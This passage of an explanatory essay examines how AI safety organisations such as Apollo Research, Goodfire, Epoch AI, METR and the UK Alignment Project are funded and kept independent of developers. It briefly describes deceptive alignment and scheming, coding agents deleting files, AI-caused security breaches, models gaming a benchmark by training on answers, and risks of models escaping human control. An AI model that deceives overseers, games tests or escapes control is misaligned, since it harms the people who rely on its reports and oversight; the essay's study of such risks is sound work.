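Someone at FAR, a safety research non-profit, warned in the discussion of Wentworth's post that most of the field's money now came directly or indirectly from Open Philanthropy. They thought the funder used its position carefully but considered the field's dependence on it unhealthy.

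If each donor has a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing in a given year, a group with one donor has the same chance of losing its whole budget. With four independent donors who each pay a quarter, that chance falls to 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The chance of losing at least a quarter rises to 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34 per cent, but most groups can survive losing a quarter. Having more donors protects a group less if their fortunes fall together, as FTX's and Open Philanthropy's did in 2022.

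MATS never took FTX money, and Kidd describes it as one of the few projects from that period to survive. He credits good management, including a policy for keeping participants safe, and his efforts to work out how Open Philanthropy made its decisions. MATS chose its mentors with a committee of the same experts Open Philanthropy would consult, and Open Philanthropy kept increasing its funding. When Haimes worried that this let a donor choose the research, Kidd answered that Open Philanthropy had come to trust MATS's choices and that MATS no longer consulted it on them. If MATS had won the same trust from the Future Fund instead, it would have lost its main donor in November 2022, however well it chose its mentors.

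Plentiful funding had also made some groups careless with their cash. The commenter from FAR admitted that its own cash management needed work and noted that safety organisations could earn about 5 per cent on money they kept in accounts that paid no interest. On $2 million, they would earn $100,000 a year, more than three times what AI Safety Camp needed to keep going.

### What the grants left behind

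Some of what FTX paid for has lasted. The Center for AI Safety is still running, and Oliver Zhang, who left MATS to co-found it, is still there. Elicit became a separate company in 2023. Kwa, the camp's critic, received $37,500 from the Future Fund for safety research and later joined METR, which measures what AI models can do.

Regranting also continued after the fund collapsed. One of the fund's regrantors had arranged a $1 million investment in Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. Austin Chen, one of Manifold's founders, later started Manifund, which uses regranting and gave early support to Neuronpedia and Timaeus.

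It is harder to say how much of this would have happened without FTX. Beckstead and his colleagues expected other funders to support most of the best projects their own staff found. They thought regranting made more difference, because they would not otherwise have heard of most of the projects it funded. A list of successes also leaves out the people who moved to the Bay Area, found no job and went home.

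In July 2022 a commenter on the fund's update proposed a way to measure the effect of its grants. If the fund used scores to decide which borderline applications to accept, it could compare projects just above the cut-off with those just below it a few years later. The two groups would have been about equally promising at the start, so any large difference in how they turned out would probably be due to the money. The fund's reviewers had already scored applications out of ten, but the fund collapsed four months after the proposal.

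## Safety organisations that sell services: Apollo Research and the start-ups

In July 2022, while the Future Fund was still making grants, the older Long-Term Future Fund awarded $30,103 to Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student in machine learning at Tübingen. The grant paid for nine months of AI safety research alongside his doctorate. Ten months later he launched Apollo Research, which by 2026 had paying customers, investors, and offices in London and San Francisco.

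Hobbhahn told a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, who quotes him in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, that he had wanted to work on AI safety but worried about money and a stable career. Once he had the grant, there was "no excuse anymore", and it encouraged him that somebody thought he was worth a bet. The funding therefore came before the organisation, though he had done some unpaid work first. *Marius Hobbhahn*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's description of the grant, says he already had a good record of publishing safety research on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers in the field post their work.

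He then paused his doctorate and joined MATS in early 2023. There he concluded that the biggest danger was deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while hiding different ones, and that nobody was building tests for it. He also found his first colleagues there. MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn* quotes him as saying that Apollo would almost certainly not exist without the programme, because founders need to know and trust one another. MATS ran on grants, so donors had paid for two steps on the way to Apollo before anyone asked them to fund Apollo.

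### From starter grant to public benefit corporation

Apollo Research opened in May 2023 with eight researchers and engineers. Rethink Priorities, an established charity, was its fiscal sponsor, meaning that it received and administered Apollo's money. Apollo had enough to start but estimated that it was $1.4 million short for the first year. In June Open Philanthropy gave it $1,535,480 (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). That summer Apollo also asked donors on Manifund for money to *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, at $150,000 to $250,000 a year each. At that cost, Open Philanthropy's grant would pay for six to ten people for a year. A later grant for general support added $2,178,700.

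At its launch Apollo was already considering becoming a company that sold audits or interpretability tools, but it was wary of the incentives. It said that ideally philanthropists and governments would cover all its costs, so that its finances would never conflict with safety.

Selling services didn't cover all of Apollo Research's costs. In its first year, the UK government's AI safety institute contracted Apollo to write tests for deception. By its *18-month update* (2024), Apollo had income from both governments and AI companies, and it had tested OpenAI's o1 model before release. It kept enough money to run for about nine months and was looking for donors who would commit at least $1 million a year. Fundraising took so much of its leaders' time that research and management suffered. Independent researchers had the same complaint about reapplying for grants, so the problem evidently affects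 even a successful organisation with a large donor.

Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter lets it weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Its main reasons were that demand for its work was growing faster than it thought a non-profit could serve, and that it wanted to operate on a much larger scale. The venture firm 50Y led the first investment round, and the other investors included the grantmaker Macroscopic. The announcement doesn't include the size of the round or Apollo's income from customers, so outsiders can't tell how long it could survive on sales alone.

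Grants had paid for much of the work that the new company wanted to use. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property, and the company then bought it from the non-profit at that price. The non-profit's remaining money is supposed to support the wider field. This arrangement is fairer to donors than giving the research to investors, although nobody can be very sure what unfinished safety research is worth.

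Apollo has also reserved two board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. The current board of three has one such director, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress. A second will join if the board grows to six. Mission directors would be a minority on either board, so they would need support from other directors to win a vote unless the company's rules give them extra powers.

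One commenter in *The case for AGI safety products*, discussed below, was from Fulcrum Research, another safety start-up. The commenter had not met an investor who cared whether Fulcrum was a public benefit corporation, and thought the same was true of a second start-up, Theorem Labs. That makes the legal form easy to adopt, but it may also mean that investors don't expect it to change what a company does.

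According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), the company was by then selling Watcher, software that monitors AI agents that write code. Security teams use it to set limits on what the agents may do, and it blocks forbidden actions as they happen. Engineers can also use it to look through past failures. A separate team studies scheming, Apollo's word for a model pursuing its own goals while appearing aligned, and a third works on government policy. Philanthropy still pays for part of the research and policy work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that in November OpenAI agreed to let evaluators from Apollo and three other groups work inside OpenAI.

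Other safety groups have changed legal form for more immediate reasons. Luthien, a non-profit, became a public benefit corporation partly because a start-up programme it had joined accepts only for-profits. It also complained that grants arrive too slowly to keep up with the market for coding agents, and it was still waiting for the American tax authorities to make donations to it tax-deductible.

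### Rejected applicants and growth targets

In September 2023, while Apollo was hiring, Hobbhahn argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that the applications Apollo had received so far could staff a handful of new groups. Many of the applicants could get jobs at leading software companies or already had them. He guessed that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many usable people as positions. The low figure counted people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the high figure included those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. He acknowledged that he had no formal method for this estimate.

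He also worked backwards from a target. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people and the Apollo space programme about 400,000, while AI safety had between 100 and 500. If solving alignment is about as hard, the field must grow roughly a thousandfold. Spread over 15 years, that means growing tenfold every five years, or

10^(1/5) ≈ 1.58,

which is 58 per cent a year. Hobbhahn expected transformative AI by 2033 or earlier and wanted much of the growth to come first, so he preferred tenfold growth every two years. The field would then have to multiply by 10^(1/2) ≈ 3.16 every year. He thought a few existing organisations might manage tenfold growth in four years, but probably not in two. A group of 20 growing at the faster rate would have 63 people after a year and 200 after two, and most of its staff would always be new.

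The comparison with the two engineering projects is the weakest part of the essay. Most people on those projects were building things that a much smaller number had designed. If Wentworth is right that nobody has worked out how to divide alignment into parts, 100,000 people would have little to do. But Hobbhahn's evidence about rejected applicants would justify some new organisations even if the field needed to grow only threefold.

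He regarded independent research as a stopgap. It suits people who can live with an uncertain income, which rules out most people with families or established careers. From what he had seen, it also put off women more than men, and many people work better in a team. One commenter had found working alone hard. After leading a team of machine-learning engineers in industry, he spent a year and a half working by himself on alignment, partly on a small grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Several safety organisations and company safety teams rejected him, and he was so tired of having no colleagues that he was considering an ordinary engineering job just to work with other people. The commenter later added that the discussion had led to a good position. He had needed an introduction more than a new organisation, though it is hard to know how many others could have found places the same way.

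Hobbhahn accepted that good research plans and experienced mentors were scarce, but he thought people could learn to provide both. A new group could spend its first year repeating and extending other people's work. He suggested that funders offer a standard package of $250,000 to $500,000 to support five people for six months. If the group failed, its members would have learned something and could look for other jobs. He thought little would be lost, because most of them would otherwise have done no safety work.

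Funders were less enthusiastic about new organisations. Cotra, who was wary of inexperienced founders, explained that Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person's training or doctorate. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund expected that, even if donations doubled, the fund would support existing grantees and more independent researchers before most new organisations. Hobbhahn considered independent research a stopgap, but the fund's choice was reasonable even if he was right about the field, because small grants let it try out many people.

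Another commenter thought many independent groups would lead to more leaks of dangerous information, more accidental progress in AI capabilities and more conflict, and wanted new teams to sit inside established organisations and answer to their leaders. Someone else had once favoured enlarging existing groups, but after asking several of them why they didn't hire more, came to think growth was harder than it looked. Big groups change direction slowly, and one team's mistakes can damage the reputation of the others.

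As a fourth objection, the commenter asked why some advertised salaries were so high if good applicants were so plentiful. Employers may have been competing with technology companies for the few people who could start work at once, while most of the surplus applicants needed training. Hobbhahn's wide range allows for this. It also means that the larger surplus he described was usable only if somebody had time to teach, the same problem Steiner had two years earlier.

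### Customers as judges

New organisations don't have to depend on grants. AE Studio, Judd Rosenblatt's software consultancy, also does alignment research and has argued that the field needs many more start-ups. Its main argument is that researchers who take on the whole alignment problem may never find out whether they are getting closer to a solution. It advises them to choose a smaller problem and find customers who have it, because if the customers keep paying, the company has probably solved something.

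A company whose coding agents keep deleting files can tell whether a monitor has stopped them. A grant gives a much weaker signal, because the donor doesn't use the work. But AE Studio concedes that customers only show what society currently believes is useful, which may differ from what is true. A monitor that misses one disastrous failure in a million tasks could still have thousands of satisfied customers.

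AE Studio also thinks that organisations that support researchers should charge for their services. A donor who pays for a shared office or an accounting service has to guess whether researchers value it. If the researchers hold the budget instead, the donor can see what they buy. Much of the revenue would still be philanthropic money, since many of the customers are charities, but the people who use the services would decide which ones to buy.

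Charging for services works only if the users have budgets. A fee for TransformerLens would have driven away students and people trying interpretability for the first time. A support organisation for established research groups could reasonably fund itself through fees, but one for newcomers will usually need a donor.

Start-ups can also raise money from people who would not donate it. AE Studio thought that safety groups often raised too little money too late, and so spent time on fundraising that they needed for research. Apollo's experience supports this. By January 2026 Hobbhahn favoured selling products much more than Apollo had at its launch. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn (2026) expected that an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027. He guessed that venture capitalists, who buy shares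 in young companies, would provide such sums faster than philanthropists.

The argument from scale has since weakened, at least for organisations that large donors already know. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. A charity with a strong record may now be able to raise a venture-sized sum without selling shares. Luthien's complaint about slow grants still applies to smaller groups.

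Hobbhahn's case depends mainly on what he calls transfer, meaning that what companies learn from building products must still be useful when AI systems can do safety research themselves. He expects those systems to be scaled-up versions of current ones. Access controls that stop a dishonest employee may also stop a misaligned AI, and a good method for monitoring ordinary mistakes may be adaptable to detecting deception. He accepts that the argument fails for anyone who thinks safety mainly needs a theoretical breakthrough. He considers monitoring the most promising product but says nobody has yet verified this in practice.

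### Conjecture and Goodfire

Lee Sharkey's career connects Apollo, which he co-founded, with two investor-backed companies. According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, he was first a research engineer at Conjecture, the company that Connor Leahy and Sid Black left EleutherAI to start. He worked there on superposition, which arises because a neural network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. A single neuron then responds to several unrelated things, so nobody can interpret it on its own. Sharkey used sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to separate these overlapping concepts into features that people can interpret.

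Sparse autoencoders later became a standard tool but turned out to have problems. At Apollo, Sharkey's team began to develop parameter decomposition, which splits up the network's weights instead of its activity. In December 2024 Apollo wanted a large funder to support an interpretability group outside the frontier companies, with ideas less closely tied to those companies' ideas. Sharkey has since taken the research to Goodfire. He has worked on the same problem with money from investors at Conjecture, mainly from donors at Apollo, and from investors again at Goodfire. He could do basic research with both kinds of funding, although the kind of funding may have affected how much money he had for it.

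Goodfire builds tools for examining and altering the inner workings of AI models. Contrary Research, a site that profiles private companies, reports that Tom McGrath, a co-founder of DeepMind's interpretability team, left Google in 2024 intending to start a company that would make interpretability useful. He joined the engineers Eric Ho and Daniel Balsam. In December 2024 Goodfire presented its product Ember as a way to scale up interpretability for aligning frontier models. The following month it released free sparse autoencoders for two of Meta's Llama models.

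Investors have since provided much more money than Apollo received in its two Open Philanthropy grants. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A*, from April 2025, already included scientific modelling in the company's plans. Partnerships in materials science and genomic medicine followed that summer and autumn. Goodfire then raised another $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, to "design models with interpretability".

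Goodfire's emphasis had moved from aligning existing models towards scientific discovery and building new models. The shift suggests where investors and partners saw value, though it doesn't prove that Goodfire did less safety work, because the company was growing and Sharkey's research continued. A tool that finds an unknown biological pattern inside a model has an obvious customer, and so does one that helps a developer train a better model. Tools that improve training may also speed up progress in AI capabilities.

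Safety work became more valuable to OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when the company was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. Sam Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times and explored buying the start-up for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. In November OpenAI admitted Goodfire as one of four outside evaluators, with the job of monitoring and debugging training runs.

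The talks support AE Studio's prediction that developers will pay for understanding and control. But OpenAI's interest grew after the breaches, which fits Hobbhahn's main worry about leaving safety to profit-seekers, that they respond to harm instead of preventing it. The talks also show a risk of taking money from investors. Investors profit when a company is sold, and the most likely buyers of a safety company include the developers it might otherwise check from outside. Anthropic is also one of Goodfire's backers, so Goodfire is a less independent centre of interpretability research than the one Apollo had hoped to create.

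### Work that nobody will buy

The general objection to funding safety through sales is that customers pay for what makes AI useful to them now. They don't pay for research on dangers that no current product causes, or for work that would probably delay or cancel a product. A company that depends on sales will do less of both. If it also has investors, its founders must show growth to raise the next round, so they will drift towards projects that investors like, even if no investor tells them to.

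This can happen to people with good intentions. Suppose a start-up employs 20 engineers to build safety monitors. Each costs $250,000 a year and brings in $200,000, so the start-up loses $1 million a year. AI companies also want practice tasks for training their models, and an engineer who builds those brings in $800,000 a year. If ten engineers switch, annual revenue rises from $4 million to $10 million, and the loss becomes a $5 million profit.

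The founders can argue that the switch will help safety because the profit could pay for 20 more engineers to build monitors, bringing the total to 30 instead of the original 20. But each of those hires would lose the company $50,000 a year, while another engineer building practice tasks would earn it $550,000. Every year, the founders will have to convince investors and employees with shares that the profit should go to monitors.

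Hobbhahn lists this temptation among the ways a safety company can be "pulled sideways". He also worries about his own motivated reasoning, since a founder can nearly always find a safety argument for the more profitable choice. He argues that founders who understand the risks will resist better than people who only want money. That is probably true, but he is comparing them with other companies, not with charities, which have to please donors but not investors.

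A commenter on *The case for AGI safety products* thought safety founders should worry less about choosing the right first product, since many successful start-ups change direction at least once. On this view, a founder should build whatever sells, then use the money and staff a year later to build something better for safety. The plan works only if the founder still wants to do this and the new staff and shareholders agree. Good intentions at the start are weak protection against losing that focus, as OpenAI began with a focus on safety and still became one of the leading developers of AI capabilities.

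AE Studio agrees that founders focus on what their investors focus on, so it wants to build a group of investors who will wait for long-term results. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Geoff Ralston describes one such attempt, his Safe AI Fund, which has invested in Apollo. He compares AI safety with cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that lets people trust the internet enough to do business on it. He also concedes that markets alone are unlikely to deal with the gravest dangers, such as misaligned systems that threaten human survival, and that these need public investment. His concession deserves some weight because, as an investor in safety companies, he has good reason to claim more for them.

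Apollo's record since it took investment is mildly reassuring. By May 2026 it had shifted its research from testing current models towards studying whether future ones will have bad aims by default, a less commercial question. This shows that investors and basic research can coexist in one company. But four months is too short a test, and philanthropists were still paying for some of the research, so it is unclear whether sales would pay for it if the donors left.

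Selling safety products may also make it more profitable to develop more powerful models. In the same discussion, a developer who was thinking of building monitors said they might simply make AI more reliable for business, which would lead companies to use more of it. Apollo replied that monitors might make everyday AI products more capable but were very unlikely to advance the most powerful models, which hundreds of people at the AI companies work on full-time. The developer answered that this left out the effect on profits.

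A monitor that cuts serious failures from four to one in every 1,000 tasks probably reduces the harm done by the agents it watches, because total failures would rise only if companies used their agents more than four times as much. The effect of the extra profit is much harder to judge, since one start-up's product will have only a small effect on investment in AI, but an industry of such products might have a large one.

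Sales can best support work on failures that already cost customers money and that customers can recognise. Agent monitoring, computer security, insurance and tools for finding weaknesses in models all fit this description, and they are useful for long-term safety to the extent that Hobbhahn's transfer argument holds. Interpretability fits less well, because customers will buy tools but have little reason to pay for checking whether the underlying methods are sound. Such checking was part of what Apollo had wanted a donor to fund.

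Tests for dangerous behaviour are harder to sell because the developer who pays for them may not like the results. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) forbids fees that depend on the result, but it can't make a developer commission a test that might delay its next model. A government can require such tests, or it can buy them directly, as the UK did in Apollo's first year. Government contracts also provide revenue, and they can fund work that no company would choose to buy.

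Hobbhahn thinks that almost all theoretical research and most work on AI governance should stay in non-profits, or in small teams that a larger organisation shields from the need to make money. Some other research could bring in a modest income as a consultancy but would never grow fast enough for investors. Founders often can't tell in advance which kind they have, so he proposes that a funder pay for six months of exploration before the founders choose a legal form. If they find a product that sells, the money would become shares in a public benefit corporation. Otherwise it would become a donation to a charity.

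## Money and access from AI developers: Epoch AI, METR and the Alignment Project

Apollo Research can refuse a fee that depends on a test's result, but it still needs OpenAI's permission to study its unreleased models. Developers can offer money and access, and an outside group can take one without the other. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, took OpenAI's money to produce a mathematics test. METR, the non-profit that measures what AI models can do, refuses developers' money but can't do much of its work without their cooperation. The Alignment Project, the research fund led by the UK government, combines money from developers, governments and charities, and a public body chooses the projects.

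| | FrontierMath (Epoch AI) | METR's assessments | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | OpenAI, after a donor paid for a pilot | Donors; developers supply free use of their models | Governments, charities and companies, including OpenAI |
| Who chooses the work | OpenAI ordered the problems and Epoch produced them | METR, if the developer agrees to take part | The UK AI Security Institute |
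| What the developer controls | Owns the problems and sees all but 50 of the solutions | Decides what METR sees and can redact what it publishes | Whether to contribute again |
| What the public learns | OpenAI's role after a delay, and its access later still | Conclusions, and whether they rest on redacted evidence | The funders' names and the size of OpenAI's gift |

### A test that its sponsor owned

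FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing AI models. It consists of very hard problems that Epoch collected from mathematicians. Nat Friedman, who also gave money to EleutherAI, paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders and reached a deal with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems.

Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. Its contract barred it from publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement without permission, which it requested but did not receive until shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December. OpenAI reported that o3 solved about 25 per cent of the problems, compared with 2 per cent for earlier models. Epoch then named its sponsor but did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could read most of the solutions.

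In January 2025, critics objected in a discussion titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* because many contributors had not known that they were writing questions for an AI company. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that its contract had limited what it could say, but that it should have made openness with contributors a condition of the deal. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* adds that the contract never stopped Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. OpenAI's terms therefore explain why Epoch did not disclose the funding publicly, but Epoch was responsible for not informing its contributors.

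The other complaint was that the score might not reflect mathematical ability, since a model trained on the answers can do well without being good at mathematics. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Besiroglu pointed out that developers benefit from tests their models have never seen. This is true of researchers who want to know how good a model is, but a company announcing a new model also benefits from a high score.

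The promise was also narrow, because a developer could keep it and still use the problems to choose between versions of a model, which would tend to raise the released model's score. OpenAI said it had not used the problems to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. The claim is plausible, because OpenAI had had the problems only briefly when it announced o3, but outsiders could not check it.

Epoch's safeguard was a holdout set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch was still finalising this set when it published its clarification. If a model does much better on the other 250 problems than on the holdout, it has probably benefited from seeing the answers. But 50 problems can reveal only a large advantage. Suppose a model can solve a quarter of the problems in each group, which are equally hard. The typical chance difference between its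 two scores is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.067,

or nearly 7 percentage points. A gap would have to reach about 13 points to be convincing at the usual statistical standard. The holdout would probably catch a model that had memorised the solutions, but it could easily miss one that had gained 5 points from some milder use of them.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about sponsorship and data access before they started work, and to publish the same information from the outset. It also contacted existing contributors individually. It kept working for OpenAI, which had already commissioned a further, harder set of problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Besiroglu as saying that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open.

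Disclosure lets a mathematician decline to help an AI company, but it doesn't change who owns the problems. Epoch may test any company's model on them and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else. OpenAI's competitors therefore can't study exactly where their models fail, as OpenAI can. A research group that doubts one of Epoch's results can't get the problems from Epoch to repeat the test unless OpenAI agrees.

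### An evaluator that takes no fee

METR relies mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers and gifts made at their direction, which excludes some donors whose wealth comes from AI shares. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. Other money has come from the Pew and Packard foundations, people at the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute. A contract to advise the European AI Office provides a small part of its income.

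METR does, however, accept what it calls "significant free tokens". These are worth money because developers normally charge for each token a model reads or writes. Once a model is on sale, METR could buy tokens with a donor's money. An unreleased model has no public price, and METR can test it only if the developer agrees.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models, most of which METR wrote in partnership with the developers. METR didn't need a company's help to report on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, because anyone can download them. It can therefore do useful work without a developer's consent, but usually after the model is in public use.

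*Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes early partnerships in which companies gave METR some non-public access and computing credits without any formal commitment. When the Alignment Research Center, from which METR grew, tested GPT-4 in 2023, it warned that reliably judging the model's dangerous abilities would require experiments on the final version, including some in which the evaluators trained the model further themselves. Such experiments need a good deal of access, which more staff would not have provided.

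In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked donors for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. In one, it planned to work with AI developers on a new series of assessments of whether the companies might soon lose control of their systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot, which covered a month from mid-February and led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had withheld nothing from publication that mattered to its conclusions.

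### Conclusions without the evidence

In an August 2026 report on the risks from its own models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

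Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, their evidence was limited to the internal version of Anthropic's report. That version contained examples missing from the public one, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Readers can learn of METR's view but can't examine the examples behind it.

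The problem was greater in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, looking at internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that Anthropic's AI development, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

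METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it couldn't describe some items clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to withhold. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's honesty and its choice of interpretation.

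Anthropic had a safety argument for the redactions as well as a commercial one. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would help other developers go faster. This is a serious concern, since detailed evidence about faster research could show others how to achieve it. But a company can give the same reason for withholding almost anything important about its research, and outsiders can't judge whether it applies to a passage they haven't read.

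In September, Cotra (2026) explained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* why private assurances are a poor substitute for transparent evidence. Ajeya Cotra, a former Open Philanthropy grantmaker, now works at METR but was giving her own views. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against settled standards, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks the field can't develop them if it has to rely on opaque judgement. A good result on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the test, and other researchers need to see the evidence to notice this sort of mistake.

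In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had published two versions of its review of the February report, the second of which anticipated changes to Anthropic's public text. METR's policy against fees probably makes it easier to criticize Anthropic, which can't threaten to stop paying it but can still stop inviting it to do reviews.

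### Who gets to look inside

The terms of access improved in 2026, at least at Anthropic. On 15 October the company announced that it would give six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. It can demand narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted content.

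Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. An evaluator in the lowest tier investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. After the review, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish. Even with excellent staff and enough money, SecureBio would still need Anthropic's approval to publish its findings.

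Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic seems to have softened its position during the talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access for outside evaluators in September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Competition can evidently lead developers to offer access that donors could not have bought.

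Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, another non-profit that studies AI systems, gave them less than Altman had promised. Apollo's team of six has four months at the company to examine whether models might work covertly against their developers. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

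The last rule reasonably protects OpenAI from misunderstandings and gossip. But when employees describe a problem that appears in no document, OpenAI can keep it out of the published report by declining to confirm it. METR has asked developers for private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about the limits on access.

Developers also choose their evaluators, which gives evaluators a reason to remain acceptable to them. The few facts available are somewhat encouraging. METR published its two critical reviews of Anthropic after receiving employee-level access, and OpenAI signed its agreement with METR less than two weeks after the second review. This is weak evidence, however, because both companies had recently made public promises, and excluding the best-known evaluator would have been embarrassing. Nobody outside the companies knows which groups they considered and rejected.

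Personal ties are another possible source of bias, and a ban on company money doesn't remove them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in the relevant report.

### A public fund between donors and researchers

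The Alignment Project addresses a different problem, which is how researchers can use developers' money without letting the developers choose the research. The AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). By February 2026 the total exceeded £27 million, including £5.6 million ($7.5 million) from OpenAI. The first round funded about 60 projects in eight countries.

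OpenAI provided about a fifth of the total. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* also lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic as supporters, along with public research agencies in Britain, Canada and Australia and several philanthropic funders. It gives an amount only for OpenAI, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fund comes from AI companies.

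The institute selects projects through its own process, and a charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers OpenAI's grant. According to Business Today, OpenAI has said that its money only increases the number of vetted projects the institute can support, and does not create a new selection process or influence the existing one.

Pooling makes it harder for a donor to punish a researcher. At the average grant of about £450,000, OpenAI's contribution would pay for 12 of the 60 projects. If OpenAI had made those 12 grants itself, it could decline to renew any that produced awkward results. Because the money is pooled, nobody can say which 12 are OpenAI's, so the company could respond to an awkward result only by withdrawing from the whole fund. That would be more conspicuous and would mostly hurt projects it had no complaint about.

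The company could still withdraw, and the institute knows this. The AI Security Institute's page on the fund indicates that the first round awarded the full £27 million. A second round was due to open in the summer of 2026, and future rounds will need new contributions. Officials might become cautious about projects likely to offend a large donor, even if nobody at the company ever mentioned those projects. A donor that committed several years' money in advance would have less of this influence.

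The government has its own interests too. Ministers presented the fund as a way to build public trust and so encourage people to adopt AI. Research that makes current systems more dependable fits this aim well, but a project that concluded that companies should not build some kind of system at all would fit it less well, even if no donor objected. The fund does get outside judgement from its seven-member advisory board. Most members are academics, but one works at Google DeepMind and another runs Redwood Research.

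The grants can include computing and advice from the institute's scientists. Much of the work they support is in subjects such as cryptography, game theory and computational complexity, where researchers can often make progress without access to unreleased models. OpenAI said that frontier developers were uniquely placed to do research that depends on advanced models and very large amounts of computing. This division suits theorists better than researchers who want to study what happens inside a particular company. An Alignment Project grant can pay those researchers' salaries, but they would still need the company to give them access.

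### Access as a separate constraint

The worked example of researchers, mentors and grantmakers assumed that money could buy more of whatever was scarce. Access is different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessment costs $500,000 and an evaluator has raised $5 million. It can afford ten assessments, but only four developers will agree to one each that year:

assessments completed = min(10, 4) = 4

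Another $5 million would raise the first number to 20, but the result would still be four. In the earlier example, a donor could end the deadlock by hiring three grantmakers. Here the evaluator would have to pay the developers for access, and no charity could offer enough to matter to companies this large.

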